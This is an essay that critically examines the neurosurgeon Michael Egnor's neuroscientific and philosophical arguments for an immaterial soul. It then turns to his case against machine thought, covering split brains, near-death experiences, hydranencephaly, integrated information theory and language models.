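Egnor traces his doubts about materialism to patients whose scans did not match their abilities. On Mind Matters' podcast *Exploring the Immaterial Mind* (2025), he describes a girl he calls Cindy, a twin born with fluid in place of what he estimates was 80% of her brain. He warned her family to expect severe disability, but she made the honor roll in high school. In *What Do People Who Are Conscious But Lack a Cortex Demonstrate?*, an interview with his co-author, O'Leary (2026), he calls such patients only "soft evidence for the soul", since others with similar scans are badly disabled. Fluid can also squeeze brain tissue into a thin layer without destroying it.

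He thinks he has harder evidence, and he and O'Leary, a Canadian journalist, set it out most fully in *The Immortal Mind* (June 2025).

### Thomistic dualism

Egnor takes his theory of the soul from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who adapted Aristotle for Christians. In this theory, every physical thing combines matter and form. Its form is roughly the organisation that makes it the kind of thing it is, and the soul is the form of a living body. Egnor describes the soul as whatever a person has one second before a sudden death and lacks one second after.

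Plants and animals therefore have souls too. A plant's soul accounts for its growth and reproduction, and an animal's adds sensation and movement. A human soul adds intellect and will. Intellect is the power to think about abstractions, so Egnor's dog, which lacks it, thinks about her dinner but never about nutrition. Will is the power to pursue what reason judges good.

In a June 2025 debate with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, excerpted in Mind Matters (2025), Egnor listed five powers for which he considers the body both necessary and sufficient: regulation of the body's internal state, movement, sensation, emotion and memory. He thinks intellect and will also ordinarily need a working brain, so a blow to the head would make him argue less well. But unlike a materialist, he thinks the brain is not sufficient for them.

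Egnor thinks a person is one substance with some immaterial powers. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that mind and body are separate substances, a thinking thing and a material thing. In Mind Matters' *The Boy Who Proved Most Theories of Consciousness Wrong* (2025), Egnor blames Descartes for modern materialism, because later thinkers could discard the thinking thing and keep the body as a machine.

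His version is harder to refute than Descartes's. Audiences often ask him about Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Egnor replies that emotion is a bodily power, so his theory predicts such changes.

### Brain stimulation and seizures

Wilder Penfield, a pioneer of epilepsy surgery, operated on about 1,100 patients while they were awake. He stimulated the exposed brain with an electrode to find the areas he must not remove, and the patients told him what they experienced. According to Egnor, both Penfield's stimulation and seizures could evoke movements, sensations, emotions and memories, but neither ever made a patient do calculus or philosophy. Penfield started as a materialist but came to doubt that the brain fully explains the mind.

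The match with Aquinas's list is striking, but the record is less tidy than Egnor suggests. At a November 2025 panel reported by Mind Matters, he claimed that no seizure has ever been reported to evoke a rational thought. Neurologists have long described "forced thinking", in which a seizure brings on an intrusive idea or a rush of thoughts that the patient cannot stop. Penfield himself used the term. An intrusive idea is far from a mathematical proof, but it is not a movement, sensation, emotion or memory either.

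Stimulation can also interrupt abstract thought. In 2002 the French neurosurgeon Hugues Duffau and his colleagues described a patient who did arithmetic during surgery. Stimulating one spot in the left parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, disrupted multiplication, and stimulating another disrupted subtraction. Egnor can accept this, because he thinks reasoning needs the brain. But that makes his argument lopsided, because he counts the failure to evoke arithmetic as evidence for his view without letting the disruption of arithmetic count against it.

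An electrode is also a crude tool. Penfield evoked memories or similar experiences in only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he stimulated. A memory is a stored pattern that a small cue can set off, but a calculation needs several steps in the right order. A random jolt of current would rarely produce a calculation, even if calculation happened entirely in the brain.

Egnor also uses Penfield's work to argue for free will. Penfield asked patients to raise an arm now and then, and at other times he made the arm rise by stimulating the brain. The patients always knew whether they or Penfield had raised it. Egnor concludes that stimulation cannot imitate the will. However, in 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported results very close to what Egnor says nobody has found. Stimulating the parietal lobe gave patients a strong wish to move a hand or to speak. With more current, some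 believed they had moved when their muscles had been inactive.

Egnor's other evidence on the will comes from an experiment in which Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to press a button whenever they liked. Electrical activity in the brain rose before they were aware of deciding. When they vetoed the decision at the last moment, Libet saw no new brain wave, and Egnor infers that the veto comes from outside the brain. But scalp electrodes miss a great deal of brain activity. In 2007 Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard scanned people who cancelled a planned action and found extra activity in part of the frontal lobe.

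### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to stop severe seizures from spreading. Egnor has done the operation and was struck by how normal the patients seemed afterwards.

He relies most on tests in which each hemisphere sees a different picture. Justine Sergent, a neuroscientist at McGill University, showed one arrow to each hemisphere, and patients could usually tell whether the two pointed the same way. Alice Cronin-Golomb ran tests of this kind on three patients at MIT. In Egnor's example, one hemisphere sees a violin and the other an artist's palette, and the patient connects them as forms of art. No part of the brain has seen both pictures, so he concludes that an immaterial intellect makes the connection.

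Koch disagreed during their debate, in an exchange transcribed in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist* (2025). He said the usual interpretation is that the operation leaves two conscious entities, and that the left hemisphere, which speaks, normally dominates. If doctors briefly anaesthetise the left, the right can take control of its side of the body. He also said that surgeons often leave some connections intact, and that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other causes.

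Egnor answered that Cronin-Golomb's patients had unusually complete cuts and did not appear to be cueing. He had read that only about 1,500 fibres still connect the hemispheres deeper in the brain, which would mean surgery cuts 99.99925% of the connections. He also cited an estimate by the Dutch neuroscientist Yair Pinto that these remaining paths carry no more than one bit per second.

Even that may be enough for the violin and the palette. Picking one category out of eight takes three bits, so a hemisphere could pass on "art" in three seconds. Egnor has a better reply for the arrows, since he says Sergent looked for a delay in her patients' answers and found none. But Pinto's work counts against Egnor here. Although Pinto concluded in 2017, as Egnor says, that the operation leaves consciousness undivided, the patients in that study could not compare pictures across the two halves of their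 vision.

Concepts can split as well. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a chicken claw was shown to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. Asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that controlled his speech evidently had no access to the reason he had chosen the shovel, so he made one up. If one undivided intellect had understood both pictures, he should have mentioned the snow.

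Egnor also calls "split consciousness" a category error, because he thinks a self is not the kind of thing a knife can divide. If that is true by definition, no result from these patients could have counted against it, so their unity isn't evidence for it.

### Patients who answer in a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a young woman who had been in a vegetative state since a car accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, her brain showed the same patterns of activity as healthy volunteers' brains. Later patients answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one scene for yes and another for no.

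Egnor argues that people whose brains are "practically destroyed" can still think, so thought must be partly separate from the brain. One of his examples is a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. But the scanner detected her thoughts as normal-looking activity in her cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the parts she needed for those thoughts were evidently working. Doctors diagnose a vegetative state from behaviour, and they may miss awareness in a patient who cannot move or speak. The neurologist Steven Novella used the same woman as evidence for materialism in NeuroLogica Blog's *Intelligent Design of the Brain* (2008), because two different thoughts produced two different patterns in her brain.

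Egnor exaggerates some of the details. He describes the vegetative state as deeper than coma and one step above brain death, but vegetative patients open their eyes and sleep and wake in cycles, which comatose patients don't. He also says that doctors can converse with about 40% of vegetative patients. The largest study, published in 2024, tested whether patients could follow instructions, which is much less than conversing. Brain scans or EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) showed signs of this in 60 of 241 unresponsive patients (25%).

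### Near-death experiences

Reports of near-death experiences would be the best kind of evidence for Egnor if they were sound, because they would show a mind at work while the brain was not. His main case is Pam Reynolds, who had an operation in 1991 for a bulging artery at the base of her brain. The surgeon, Robert Spetzler, chilled her body, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head. Afterwards she described instruments and conversations in the operating room, and said she had watched from above. Egnor says she left her body as soon as her heart stopped.

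The main problem is that none of the details she described that others could check dates from the period when her brain was silent. Those details were mostly a bone saw and a remark about the small blood vessels in her groin. Both come from the early part of the operation, when she was under anaesthetic but her heart was beating and her brain had blood. She also remembered a song that was playing while the surgeons closed the wound, after they had restarted her heart. Sceptics think that she partly woke under the anaesthetic and heard the operation. Egnor replies that devices in her ears blocked normal hearing. The devices would have made hearing difficult, and nobody can now establish what she heard.

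Hall (2026), in *Pam Reynolds, and putting 'out-of-body experiences' to the scientific test*, goes further and considers the idea refuted. That is too strong, but the tests have gone badly for Egnor's side. Researchers have placed images in hospitals where only someone outside their body, such as near the ceiling, could see them. In a study published in 2023, none of the 28 cardiac arrest survivors interviewed could identify the image.

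Egnor finds stories more convincing when someone near death meets a relative not yet known to have died. *The Immortal Mind* tells of a boy named Eddie who met his sister Teresa during a near-death experience. His father had spoken to her two days before, but then learned from her college that she had died in a car accident the previous day. People remember and retell such stories because the relative turned out to be dead. If Teresa had been well, her parents would probably have put the vision down to illness.

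Novella objected to this line of argument as early as 2009, after Egnor said in an interview that people have mental processes while the heart is stopped, sometimes with no detectable brain waves. Novella called the claim "utterly false" and noted that Egnor himself had described the evidence as anecdotal (NeuroLogica Blog, 2009).

O'Leary concedes that even a genuine case would not prove immortality, since only people who came back can tell us about it. In CBHD's *A Science-Based Case for the Immortality of the Human Soul*, she says that she and Egnor argue for immortality from philosophy instead. They argue that abstract thought and moral choice are immaterial and so need not die with the body.

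### Children born without cerebral hemispheres

Egnor's most interesting evidence comes from hydranencephaly, a condition in which massive strokes before birth destroy most or all of the cerebral hemispheres, including the cortex, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and cerebellum survive, along with some of the structures just above the brainstem. In hydrocephalus, by contrast, the cortex may be stretched thin but is still there.

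About 20 years ago Egnor treated a boy with the condition, whom he calls Joey. Joey never learned to walk or speak, but he laughed, enjoyed his family, was friendly to the staff and cried when medical procedures frightened him. Egnor has no doubt that he was conscious. Most theories of consciousness place it in the cortex or in exchanges between the cortex and deeper structures, so one such child would refute them.

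Scientific American also reports that at least a few of these children appear conscious, can tell familiar people from strangers and prefer some music to other music. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that the upper brainstem can bring information together well enough to guide purposeful behaviour. Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed the children's caregivers and suggested that this system may sustain a conscious state on its own. A reflex wouldn't easily explain a preference for familiar people, though parents may read too much into a smile.

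Novella rejects the observation and told Popular Mechanics in April 2026 that nobody without a cortex is conscious. He also stressed plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, which is why a child can cope with a loss that would devastate an adult. Egnor calls the casual use of plasticity "junk science" and says people invoke it when they can't explain a patient. Egnor has a point, since the word alone doesn't identify which tissue is responsible. But Aleman and Merker make the idea more specific by suggesting that a brainstem that develops without ever receiving signals from a cortex may come to work differently from an adult's.

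A materialist could also question whether the cortex is entirely missing. Egnor acknowledges that some of the children have tiny remnants of it. These remnants weaken any claim that a single case is conclusive, although it would be surprising if a few damaged pieces of cortex did everything that cortical theories require.

#### How many children there are

In the Intelligent Design the Future podcast episode *Neurosurgeon and Engineer Critique a Materialist Theory of Consciousness* (2026), Egnor said that 15,000 people worldwide have hydranencephaly. He gave no source, and on the earlier podcast he had said "tens of thousands".

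By a rough estimate, Egnor's figure of 15,000 is the right order of magnitude but probably somewhat high, and "tens of thousands" looks too high. Medical references commonly give a rate of less than 1 in 10,000 births. With about 130 million births a year, that means at most 13,000 affected babies annually. Most die within a year, though a few live for decades; O'Leary mentions patients aged 20, 22 and 32. If average survival is about one year, at most about 13,000 are alive at any time.

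Many of those counted are also young babies, who behave much like other newborns at first and so provide little evidence about consciousness. The number who have lived long enough to show what Joey showed must be much smaller. But Egnor needs only a few well-studied children for his argument, with scans that show how much cortex each one has.

#### Solms and the brainstem

Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist, accepts Egnor's observation but draws a different conclusion. In a 2021 discussion with Egnor, transcribed that year in Mind Matters' *Consciousness*, he said the brainstem is the source of consciousness. Damage to an area of its core about the size of a match head abolishes consciousness, while children with no cortex wake, sleep, and show fear, irritation and joy at the right moments.

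Solms is not a materialist either. He thinks mind and body are two appearances of one underlying thing, much as we see lightning and hear thunder from the same event. But materialists can also accept his account of where consciousness arises, so Joey's case can refute cortical theories of consciousness without refuting materialism.

Egnor answers that the brainstem provides arousal, and that arousal is not consciousness. A dreamer is conscious without being aroused, he says, and some vegetative patients can do simple sums. His distinction matches the usual view, which *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis* (Akbari, van Erp and Fisher, 2024) describes as the brainstem regulating arousal and the cortex handling awareness. But his examples don't help him much, because dreamers and vegetative patients who do sums have a working cortex. Solms also thinks the brainstem produces feeling,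 not just wakefulness, and these children show feeling.

Egnor's own theory causes a further difficulty. Joey showed emotion, sensation and recognition, which Egnor thinks the body is sufficient to produce, but not abstract reasoning, the one kind of thought that Egnor thinks goes beyond the brain. So the loss of the hemispheres left the supposedly material powers partly intact and removed any sign of the immaterial one. Joey may have had an intellect that he couldn't express, but his behaviour would not be evidence of it.

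Egnor says the children are conscious because every human being has a spiritual soul. But he thinks dogs have no immaterial powers, and he doesn't doubt that his dog gets excited about dinner. If a dog can feel excitement without an immaterial soul, a child with a working brainstem may be able to as well.

### Novella and the god of the gaps

Egnor and Novella were already arguing about the mind in 2007, but their main exchange began in early 2008, after Novella wrote that every prediction of materialism had come true. Egnor told readers that when a scientist says such a thing, "you're being had", because no theory fits all the evidence. He thought at least one prediction had failed. If materialism is true, he argued, every thought should correspond to a particular state of the brain's molecules, and he said there was "not a shred" of evidence for that.

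Novella replied that materialism doesn't predict that scientists will already have instruments that good. He compared Egnor's method to the "god of the gaps", the fallacy of treating whatever science hasn't explained as the work of God. He thinks intelligent design does this with unexplained steps in evolution, and that Egnor was doing it with unexplained steps between neurons and thoughts. Since science will always be incomplete, Egnor could always point to another gap.

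Egnor also asked whether he and Novella must be in identical brain states when both think that the White House is in Washington. Novella answered that two brains can store the same fact differently. Two books can likewise contain the same sentence in different typefaces.

The predictions Novella counted as successful included that damage to the brain damages the mind and that mental development follows brain development. Egnor's theory predicts most of this too, since he thinks the brain is ordinarily necessary for thought. Novella's first prediction, that there will be no mental phenomena without brain function, is the one that separates their views, so the timing of Pam Reynolds's experience matters a great deal.

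Egnor answers the gaps charge by arguing that the missing explanation differs in kind from an ordinary unsolved problem. In June 2008 he based a post on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does and the "hard" problem of explaining why any of it comes with experience. More neuroscience of the usual sort might never solve the hard problem. Novella replied on NeuroLogica Blog that Egnor's dualism adds nothing to the explanation of consciousness.

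The hard problem gives Egnor a reasonable defence of dualism in general. It gives less support to his particular kind, because it concerns every sort of experience, including the smell of dinner, which he assigns to the body. His case from split brains does have the form Novella complained of. Egnor says it disproves materialism on present evidence, and that a materialist could answer it only by finding another physical path between the hemispheres, a discovery he says he is open to.

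### The debate with Koch

Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, hosted Egnor and Koch in June 2025 for the magazine's *A Debate on the Mind, Soul, and the Afterlife*. Koch is a leading defender of integrated information theory, the view that consciousness is the information a system holds as a whole.

Koch's best example was a 14-year-old girl with a tumour near the corpus callosum who had sudden bouts of intense guilt. Stimulating the area produced guilt, and the bouts stopped after surgeons removed the tumour. Koch asked what was left for a soul to explain. Egnor joked that the surgeons had removed her Catholicism, then replied that guilt is an emotion and that emotions come from the brain.

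That is consistent with Aquinas, who classed the emotions as bodily centuries before anyone stimulated a brain. But guilt is not much like hunger, because feeling guilty normally involves thinking you have done wrong, and Egnor counts moral judgement as immaterial. He could separate the feeling from the judgement, and perhaps the girl felt guilty about nothing in particular. Still, if he classes a mental state as bodily whenever an electrode produces it, no electrode can ever produce an immaterial one.

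Koch also proposed a thought experiment, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025). He predicted that if engineers connected his brain to Egnor's with enough fibres, the two minds would abruptly merge into one. Egnor answered that a natural case already exists in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the relay stations deep in the brain. They share some sight, touch and emotion but have different personalities, and each had to learn mathematics for herself.

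It was a quick and effective reply, but the twins fit Koch's view equally well. He pointed out that each has her own pair of cortical hemispheres, so a materialist would also expect two intellects. Twins who shared a prefrontal cortex would be a better test, because Koch thinks they would have a single intellect, while Egnor's theory implies two.

### What a failure to localise can show

Egnor's arguments from Penfield and from split brains rely on the same step. Researchers look for the part of the brain that produces abstract thought and don't find one, so he concludes that the power of abstract thought is immaterial. This follows only if a physical power must have a location that researchers can find with an electrode or a knife.

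Many physical abilities don't depend on a single part. If reasoning requires many brain regions to work together in the right order, then stimulating one point should often disrupt it and almost never produce it, which is roughly what surgeons find.

Egnor objects to this reply. He calls modern materialism an updated phrenology, after the old belief that each faculty has its own patch of brain, and says that materialists retreat to "the integration of all these areas" when they can't find that patch. He is right to want more than the word "integration". Materialists should say which regions take part in a calculation and what happens when one of them fails. They can begin to do so for arithmetic, since strokes in the left parietal lobe can take away a person's ability to calculate while leaving much of their speech intact.

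Egnor replies that a broken phone goes silent even though the caller was never inside it. No brain injury could refute this answer, and it is a fair warning against inferring too much from brain damage. But we believe in callers because we can meet them or ring them on another phone. Comparable evidence for the intellect would be a person reasoning while the relevant parts of the brain were demonstrably inactive, such as a patient who correctly described a hidden image displayed while no blood was reaching the brain. Even a sympathetic reviewer for CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre, describes the medical cases as "not conclusive in themselves". Egnor could also defend the immaterial intellect by philosophical argument alone, as Aquinas did.

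## His case that machines cannot think, and the replies

In his main essay on AI, which grew out of his July 2018 talk at the launch of the Walter Bradley Center, Egnor bases his case on what it means for a thought to be about something. The quickest argument from his view of the mind would be that if abstract thought does not come from the brain, copying the brain in silicon won't produce it either.

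### The 2018 argument

His target is "computer functionalism", the view that the mind stands to the brain as software stands to hardware. Egnor argues against it in four steps:

1. Every thought is about something, such as a holiday, politics or one's family. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and Egnor also calls it meaning. He takes the point from Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century German philosopher.
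2. No material object is about anything in itself. A mountain, a rock or a pen is just an object.
3. Computation matches inputs to outputs by a rule, and the rule works the same way whatever the symbols mean.
4. So computation is not thought, and any meaning in a computer's output came from people.

Egnor uses a word processor as his example. You can type "broccoli tastes good" and then "broccoli tastes bad" in the same program on the same computer, and Egnor calls the computation identical although the meanings are opposite. Similarly, the same digital camera can photograph a sunny day or a starry night. He compares a computer to pen and paper, which can record, distort or conceal a thought but can't have one.

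### Broccoli and language models

The word processor's two runs are not quite identical, because different letters make it store different numbers. But Egnor's argument needs only the weaker claim that the difference depends on spelling, not meaning. That is true of a word processor, which would process "broccoli tastes Tuesday" in the same way.

That claim is harder to make about a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. After "broccoli tastes good, so the child", a competent model will assign a higher probability to the child asking for more, and after "broccoli tastes bad, so the child", to the child leaving it on the plate. The program is the same both times, but the result depends on the sentence's content.

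Researchers had seen something like this inside a network a year before Egnor's essay. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, though nobody had labelled the reviews for the network. When they set that unit's value by hand, the network generated positive or negative text to match.

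This doesn't prove that the network understood the reviews, since a thermometer also tracks temperature without understanding it. Egnor could add that each multiplication inside the network still happens without regard to meaning. But a neuron also fires without regard to what the thought is about, and the same brain can think that broccoli tastes good on Monday and bad on Tuesday. So the example can't distinguish brains from computers.

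Egnor's essay was about word processors, so his reply here has to be reconstructed. He would probably say that the network borrows its meaning from the customers who wrote the reviews, and that brains alone don't produce meaning either. The second claim fits his other beliefs, but it means the broccoli example adds nothing to his argument. If a brain alone grasps meaning no more than a word processor does, the argument depends entirely on step 2, that no material thing is about anything in itself. The first claim leaves open whether the network now has the meaning it borrowed, since children also get their words from other people, although a child has tasted broccoli and a model trained only on text has not.

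Egnor writes that Brentano settled the matter "decisively", but philosophers still dispute step 2. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, for instance, tried to explain how a physical state can be about something. Suppose a cell in a frog's visual system fires when a fly passes, and frogs have that cell because it helped their ancestors catch flies. On this kind of theory, the firing is about flies, and it is mistaken when a pellet triggers it and the frog snaps. Critics ask why the firing is about flies rather than small dark moving things, and nobody has given an answer that most philosophers accept.

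Egnor's dog is a more awkward case for him than the frog. He believes that she thinks about her dinner and that dogs have no immaterial powers. On his own account, a creature can have intentionality without an immaterial mind, so the lack of an immaterial mind can't be the reason that computers have no intentionality.

He could reply that a dog is alive and a computer is not. He made a similar point about people at a November 2025 debate, calling machines "artifacts cobbled together" and people "natural living creatures", as reported in Mind Matters' *Are Human Beings Machines?* (2025). The distinction matters to a follower of Aristotle because a living thing has a form of its own, while a machine has only the arrangement its makers gave it. This argument is better than the one about broccoli, but it concerns life, and a materialist could accept a version of it.

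### The 2021 essay

In a March 2021 Mind Matters article, *Why “the Mind Is Just a Computation” Is a Fatally Flawed Idea*, Egnor criticized the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is rule-governed processing of symbols or information. He named the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor as prominent defenders of the theory, although Putnam later rejected it.

Egnor now claimed that all mental states are about something. This is a stronger claim than he needs for his argument, and it is probably false, since a dull ache or a vague anxiety doesn't seem to be about anything. It would also rule out the easiest reply to Koch's example of the patient with a brain tumour, that her guilt was about nothing in particular.

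The essay makes two new arguments. One is that a symbol presupposes the thing it represents. A city must exist before anyone can map it, and the map is clearly not the city. Egnor argues that the text on his screen likewise presupposes his thought and can't be that thought. He concludes that thoughts can't be symbols, so thinking can't be the manipulation of symbols.

This works for the text on the screen, which expresses a thought that Egnor already had. But Fodor held that a thought about Paris is itself a symbol that represents Paris, not that the brain contains symbols of thoughts. Such a symbol presupposes the city, as a map does, and nothing in Egnor's argument prevents it from being the thought.

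His other argument comes from the philosopher John Searle. The molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the steps of WordStar, an old word processor. If running a program only requires matching its steps, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is also running whatever program a brain runs. The wall would then be thinking, a conclusion Mind Matters readers could agree is absurd.

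Defenders of the computational theory reply that running a program takes more than matching one sequence of steps. The system must also be one that would have responded correctly to different input. Pressing a different key changes what WordStar does, but the wall has no keys to press. The molecules' movements match WordStar's steps only because someone recorded the movements and then paired them with the steps. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether running the right program is enough to make a system think.

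### Searle and Seth

Searle's better-known argument, from 1980, is directly about that question. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

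Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics think he would then contain a second system that does. People's intuitions differ on this, and the debate still rests largely on those intuitions.

The thought experiment is close to Egnor's third step, but Searle drew a different conclusion about the mind. He thought brains produce understanding through their biology, as stomachs produce digestion, and that a machine with the same causal powers could think. He considered people to be such machines. Michael Shermer likewise told the November 2025 audience that humans are evolved biological machines.

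Egnor rules out thinking machines by definition. In a December 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that a machine is "defined as something that doesn't have a mind". If so, no machine can think, but only because anything that could think would not count as a machine. The definition doesn't show that engineers couldn't build such a thing.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued against conscious AI without appealing to a soul in his essay "The Mythology of Conscious AI" (2026). He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. He argues that a brain exists to keep a body going and its cells must constantly maintain themselves, so a mind can't be cleanly separated from a living brain the way software can be separated from a computer. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and Seth sees no good reason to expect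 a simulated brain to feel anything.

Seth is more cautious than Egnor. He doesn't claim to have proved that conscious AI is impossible, and he separates consciousness from intelligence and accepts that machines can be intelligent. Egnor denies that machines can have either. Seth's argument could fail if engineers built something with a metabolism, or if life turned out not to matter for consciousness. But he and Searle show that someone can doubt that machines can think or feel and still be a materialist about people. Egnor's conclusion about AI therefore doesn't depend on his dualism or support it.

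### The paper on integrated information theory

Egnor's most technical work on the subject is "Computational and Neuroscientific Objections to Integrated Information Theory", which he wrote with Robert Marks, the director of the Bradley Center. Koch defended integrated information theory (IIT) against Egnor in 2025.

Marks described the paper's history on the August 2026 episode of Intelligent Design the Future. The journal Entropy had invited Egnor to submit a paper. Egnor chose to write about IIT and brought in Marks for the mathematics. One reviewer kept objecting and asked them to acknowledge "the shortcomings of their contentions". Marks took this as a demand that they debate themselves, which he said the journal didn't ask of papers in favour of IIT. He wrote to the editor-in-chief, Kevin Knuth, asking for a decision either way, and says he never got one.

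The two then submitted the paper to BIO-Complexity, where Marks is editor-in-chief. Marks says he gave it to the managing editor, Douglas Axe, who chose someone to arrange the reviews without telling Marks who it was. Marks (2026) listed the paper as "in press" in a letter that January, and it appeared in the journal's 2026 volume.

Egnor calls Entropy's conduct "abject cowardice" and thinks a materialist could have made the journal's cover with the same critique. Only Marks's side is public, and if Knuth never answered, that was poor treatment. But asking authors to discuss the weaknesses of their argument is an ordinary request. Entropy had also already published Mallatt's (2021) *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, which assesses IIT and compares it with a rival biological theory. The journal was evidently willing to print doubts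 about IIT, though this doesn't show how it would treat an argument for an immaterial intellect. At BIO-Complexity, an editor who steps aside still leaves the decision to colleagues who work under him.

Critics of intelligent design discussed the result in an online forum thread, *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*. One of them, who admitted to no expertise in IIT, complained that apart from the computational part, the paper mainly faults the theory for leaving out the soul. Another objected to a passage in which Egnor and Marks compare brain imaging with phrenology, saying that both attribute mental states to measurable physical features. That is true, but phrenologists' predictions failed, while Adrian Owen's patients answered questions through a scanner.

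#### Counting the splits

The computational objection is that nobody can calculate Φ (phi), the quantity that IIT identifies with consciousness. Calculating it means, roughly, taking every way of cutting a system into two parts and measuring how much information the whole has beyond the parts. Φ is the value for the cut that loses the least information.

The number of cuts is easy to work out. Each of *n* elements can go on the left or the right, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping left and right doesn't change the cut, so half of these are duplicates, and one of the rest puts everything on the same side. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1:

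| Elements | Two-way cuts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 28 | 134,217,727 |
| 267 | about 10⁸⁰ |
| 86 billion (neurons in a brain) | 1 followed by about 26 billion zeros |

On the podcast, Marks said that the number for 28 elements is 10⁸⁰, about the number of atoms in the universe. He meant 28, because he explained it as the letters of the alphabet plus two. The correct number of ways to cut 28 elements into two parts is about 134 million, and a computer checking a million a second would finish in a little over two minutes. Allowing cuts into any number of parts raises the total to only about 6 × 10²¹.

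The objection to IIT still holds despite the mistake. Marks's figure for the whole brain is right, and each cut takes a lot of work to evaluate, so no one will ever compute Φ for a human brain by checking every cut. The software researchers use for exact calculations becomes impractical beyond about a dozen elements.

But a quantity can be real even if nobody can compute it that way. The entropy of a gas depends on the number of ways its molecules could be arranged, which is far larger than 10⁸⁰, yet chemists can work out the entropy from measurements of heat and temperature. Supporters of IIT need a similar shortcut, and they have a partial one in a test that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the electrical response. The response is more complex in people who are awake than in people who are deeply asleep or anaesthetised. Rival theories can also explain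 this result, so the test falls well short of measuring Φ.

Marks also says that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has falsified IIT. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson described simple arrangements of logic gates that would have an enormous Φ and so, under IIT, would be more conscious than people. Giulio Tononi, who originated the theory, accepted that a suitable grid of gates would be conscious. Aaronson's argument is therefore convincing only to people who are more confident that the grid feels nothing than that IIT is true, which probably includes most people.

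This is hard to reconcile with Marks's other complaint, that IIT is untestable pseudoscience. For that he cites a statement by 124 scholars. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, including the leading materialist Daniel Dennett, made the case in Nature Neuroscience in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025). In the same issue, Seth and a co-author defended IIT as a bold theory and wrote that researchers have "the right to be wrong", as Scientific American reported. Egnor sided with Seth on this point, telling Marks that if a theory has turned out to be wrong, it must have been testable, so it was science.

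Egnor's own argument against IIT is that children without cerebral hemispheres are conscious. That would count against Koch's view that human consciousness arises mainly in the cortex. It doesn't refute IIT, because a brainstem has many interacting parts and, as Mallatt notes, even simple systems with interacting parts have some consciousness under IIT.

#### What IIT implies about computers

Marks told listeners that according to IIT, AI will become conscious if engineers keep making it more complex. But Tononi and Koch, the theory's founders, wrote in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. In their theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, not on the program it runs, and an ordinary chip has the wrong physical organisation. Tononi has since co-authored a paper on the subject,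 *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025).

They allow that hardware built more like a brain could be conscious, which Egnor would deny. But he holds that the computers running today's language models are not conscious, and the theory he attacks implies the same.

He also objects to the wider idea that consciousness emerges from complexity. He said on Intelligent Design the Future that "emergence" is only an expression of surprise, and that surprise can't explain mental states because it is one. But water is liquid because of how its molecules attract and slide past one another, and it would be liquid even if nobody were around to be surprised. The real difficulty for emergence is that no one has derived experience from the behaviour of neurons or chips, as physicists can derive liquidity from the behaviour of molecules.

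### Neural networks and mathematics

In the same episode, Marks asked whether training neural networks, including large language models, resembles the way a brain rewires itself. Egnor agreed, "very much so", and said we can learn a lot from such models. But he said they can model only movement, perception, memory and emotion, the four things Penfield could evoke with an electrode. He said they are "not models of intellect" and joked that a person who thinks their computer has political opinions needs a psychiatrist.

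That gets the record of language models almost backwards. They have no limbs and no known emotions, and they are very good at mathematics and logic, the activities that Egnor assigns to the intellect. One example comes from Aaronson's own field. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reported in "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on certain problems. Aaronson (November 2026) wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof also has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

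The proof shows that a physical system can produce new and difficult mathematics, but not that the system understood the theorem or had any experience of finding it. Egnor can say, as Searle could, that the understanding began when the experts read the proof. Anyone who thinks understanding is just the ability to explain, apply and extend an idea will disagree, and more proofs won't settle that dispute.

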